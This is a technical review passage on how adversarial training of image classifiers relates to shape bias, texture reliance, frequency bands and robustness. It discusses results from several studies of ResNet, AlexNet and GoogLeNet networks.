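Let $\ell$ be the loss of a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most without exceeding a limit $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss:

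$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The limit on an attacker's change depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

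The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that raise the loss and brings the perturbation back within the limit after each step. Adversarial training repeats this for every training image, which makes it slow.

### From robustness to shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained some ResNet-18s normally and others adversarially, against several kinds of attack. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they added a control, an "underfit" network that was trained normally but had similarly low accuracy. They then altered photographs that each network had classified correctly and measured how many it still recognised. The adversarially trained network in the table was trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

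| | Ordinary | Underfit | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised (Tiny ImageNet) | 7.3% | 7.2% | 18.8% |
| Extreme saturation (Tiny ImageNet) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 34.0% |
| Stylised (Caltech-256) | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Cut into 16 pieces and shuffled (Caltech-256) | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

Extreme saturation pushes every colour value to its minimum or maximum, which removes much of the texture and sharpens edges. Adversarial training improved accuracy on saturated and stylised images but reduced it when shuffling pieces of the image broke up the shape. The underfit network also did worse than the ordinary one on shuffled images, so lower general accuracy may explain part of that drop, but not all.

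Another of their tests suggests that the change can be described more simply as a shift away from relying on fine detail. When Zhang and Zhu removed the fine detail from Caltech-256 photographs, an adversarially trained network still recognised 71.1% of them, and an ordinary one only 15.8%. When they left only the fine detail, the adversarially trained network recognised 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%. The effect of training also depends on the kind of attack. Maps of the most influential pixels traced the objects' contours after training against PGD, but not after training against slight spatial distortions.

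Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, extended the comparison to full ImageNet. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 26% to 65% for AlexNet, from 25% to 66% for GoogLeNet and from 22% to 70% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 57.9%.

The higher scores come partly from more shape answers. Each of the six networks gave a shape or texture answer for between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 conflict images. Given this range and their scores, the ordinary ResNet-50 gave at most 195 shape answers, and the adversarially trained one gave at least 470.

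Chen and colleagues also altered photographs that both versions of a network classified correctly:

| | Scrambled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
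| ResNet-50, ordinary | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

These results mostly match Zhang and Zhu's, although GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images after adversarial training. Silhouettes remained hard for all three networks. Two of them also became less accurate on images with common corruptions, despite their much higher shape bias.

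### What changes inside the network

Chen and colleagues found that shape-biased networks contain fewer units that detect whole objects, although their shape bias might suggest more. They used Network Dissection, which compares where a unit responds with regions that people have labelled, and names the unit after the concept with the best overlap. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors and added 34% more texture detectors, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors and gained 40 sky detectors. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images also shifted from objects and parts towards colours and textures.

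To find out what these units do, the researchers switched them off one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. The "texture" units mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers in the ordinary AlexNet, but about equally for both in the adversarially trained one. A unit labeled "striped" may respond to any set of parallel edges, including those of an object's outline, so the label alone does not show which cue the unit supports.

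Adversarial training also made the filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet smoother, with much smaller differences between neighbouring weights. Random noise in the image passed through AlexNet's ordinary first layer but hardly affected the output of the smoother one. ResNet-50's filters did not become smoother on average, so smoother filters cannot fully explain its 70% shape bias.

These findings are consistent with a network that has stopped using fine detail and now combines simple, coarse features. They give little reason to think it has learned to represent global shape. Adversarial training also did little to improve results on the visual anagrams.

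### From shape to robustness

In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019), Co and colleagues tested whether stylised training, which increases shape bias, protects networks from universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image to raise the total loss over all of them. The team computed one for each of the four ResNet-50s that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) or both, and limited the change in each pixel value to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255.

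Each pattern reduced the accuracy of the network it was made for, to 7.5% for the ordinary network, 7.7% for the SIN network and 8.3% for the jointly trained one. The SIN network was the most resistant to patterns made for the other networks, so stylised training seems to change which features an attacker can exploit without making the network harder to fool with a pattern made for it.

Averaging the predictions of these three networks raised the worst accuracy to 20.4%. But Co and colleagues tested the average only against patterns made for single networks. A pattern designed for all three together might lower accuracy further.

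Attacks on individual images give a similar result. Gavrikov and Keuper attacked their ResNet-50s with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of only 0.5/255, half a brightness level, because networks without adversarial training fail almost completely under stronger attacks.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| SIN | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% |
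| SIN and ImageNet | 35% | 74.6% | 22.5% |
| Modern recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Random noise | 51% | 67.2% | 48.3% |

The SIN network had the highest shape bias of all 48 networks but did worse under attack than the ordinary network. Its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs does not explain the difference, because it also kept a smaller share of that accuracy under attack (20%, against 24% for the ordinary network). The network with the modern recipe had a lower shape bias than the ordinary network but was correct more than twice as often under attack.

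Other methods have produced more favourable results. *Shift from Texture-Bias to Shape-Bias* reports better robustness to attacks after training on images with deformed edges. But the method also generates new training images, so the gain could come from more varied data rather than a stronger shape bias.

### The peak near a balanced shape bias

Among the adversarially trained networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy under attack increased with shape bias until shape bias reached about 50%, then declined. They suggest that shape bias may limit how robust a network can be, with a balance of shape and texture working best, but warn that the correlation may be spurious because all the top networks were adversarially trained.

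The networks trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit show the pattern. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of ordinary accuracy that remains under attack.

| Training limit (out of 255) | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 75.8% | 18.9% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 73.7% | 65.1% | 88% |
| 1 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
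| 2 | 54% | 69.1% | 65.3% | 94% |
| 4 | 62% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 96% |
| 8 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

The share of accuracy kept under attack never falls. Accuracy under attack declines after the peak because the networks become worse at classifying photographs in general, and the test attack is too weak for stronger training to help much more. The peak's position therefore probably depends on the attack's strength. Zhang and Zhu tested their networks with a limit of 8/255, sixteen times as high as in this test. On Caltech-256, accuracy under that attack rose from 1.7% to 31.2% as the training limit increased from 1/255 to 8/255, with no decline. Their networks and images were different, but the comparison gives good reason to doubt that a shape bias of 50% is best in general.

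### Frequency bands as a possible common cause

Low frequencies in an image carry its coarse structure, while high frequencies carry its fine detail. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks use to recognise objects. They added noise to low-contrast greyscale photographs, one frequency band at a time, and found how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough to reduce accuracy that far, recognition must depend on that band.

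They fitted a Gaussian curve to the results and measured the band's width at half the curve's height. People's band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so their highest frequencies were roughly 5 to 64 times their lowest.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and width, the band's centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%. The same three properties accounted for 66% of the variation in attack robustness among the adversarially trained networks. But the relation with width was reversed, with stronger adversarial training both widening the band and making networks more robust.

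Adversarial training makes networks more robust but widens their band, which does not support Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that narrowing the band might improve robustness. It also raises shape bias, even though a wider band went with less shape bias across all the networks, so band width is a poor candidate for a common cause of shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the measurement with more images and a correction for networks that do badly at low contrast. They again found that robustness to attacks went with a wider band, while other kinds of generalisation went with a narrower one.

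Reliance on coarse structure is a better candidate. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) studied the rise in shape bias across several architectures, including transformers, and also proposed an explanation based on frequency. Attacks on ImageNet networks mainly change high frequencies, so a network can resist them by ignoring fine detail, which also makes it less responsive to textures such as fur. Training with random noise should have a similar effect, and the noise-trained network in the earlier table had both a fairly high shape bias and good resistance to the weak attack.

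This would also explain why stylised training fails to protect networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks with more shape bias generally performed better on low-frequency images (correlation 0.66), but the network trained on stylised images (SIN) was an exception. When only low frequencies were left, it kept 56% of its accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 63%. It had learned to disregard misleading textures but still used fine detail, which an attacker can change.

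### What the conflict test measured

Kim and colleagues dispute that adversarial training changes shape preference. They compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. On the conflict images, shape preference rose significantly (p = 0.00005). On REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images, it did not change significantly (p = 0.489), and adversarial training did not make the networks more sensitive to either cue.

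Kim and colleagues think the second result is right, because adversarial perturbations leave both shape and texture almost unchanged to people. But Zhang and Zhu's filtered photographs suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail from changes people cannot see. A p-value of 0.489 is also not evidence that preference stayed the same, especially across 12 networks whose adversarial training ranged from weak to strong.

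Two other tests gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues found no significant change with Tartaglini and colleagues' white-background images (p = 0.469), but they found a significant change with Burgert and colleagues' cue-suppression test (p = 0.000002).

The older result accurately describes how these networks answer conflict images, but it does not show that they became better at recognising shape. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points for texture and 2 for shape. If training lowers these to 1 and 1.5, the classifier switches from texture to shape, although it now responds less to both. Something similar may have happened in the network with the strongest preference for shape on the conflict images, which was less sensitive to shape on REFINED-BIAS than the ordinary network was.

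How an image presents shape may also matter. The shape images in REFINED-BIAS consist of white lines, which are fine detail, while the silhouettes of Chen and colleagues are large solid areas. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on those silhouettes from 4% to 22%, so it may improve recognition of coarse forms but not of contours.
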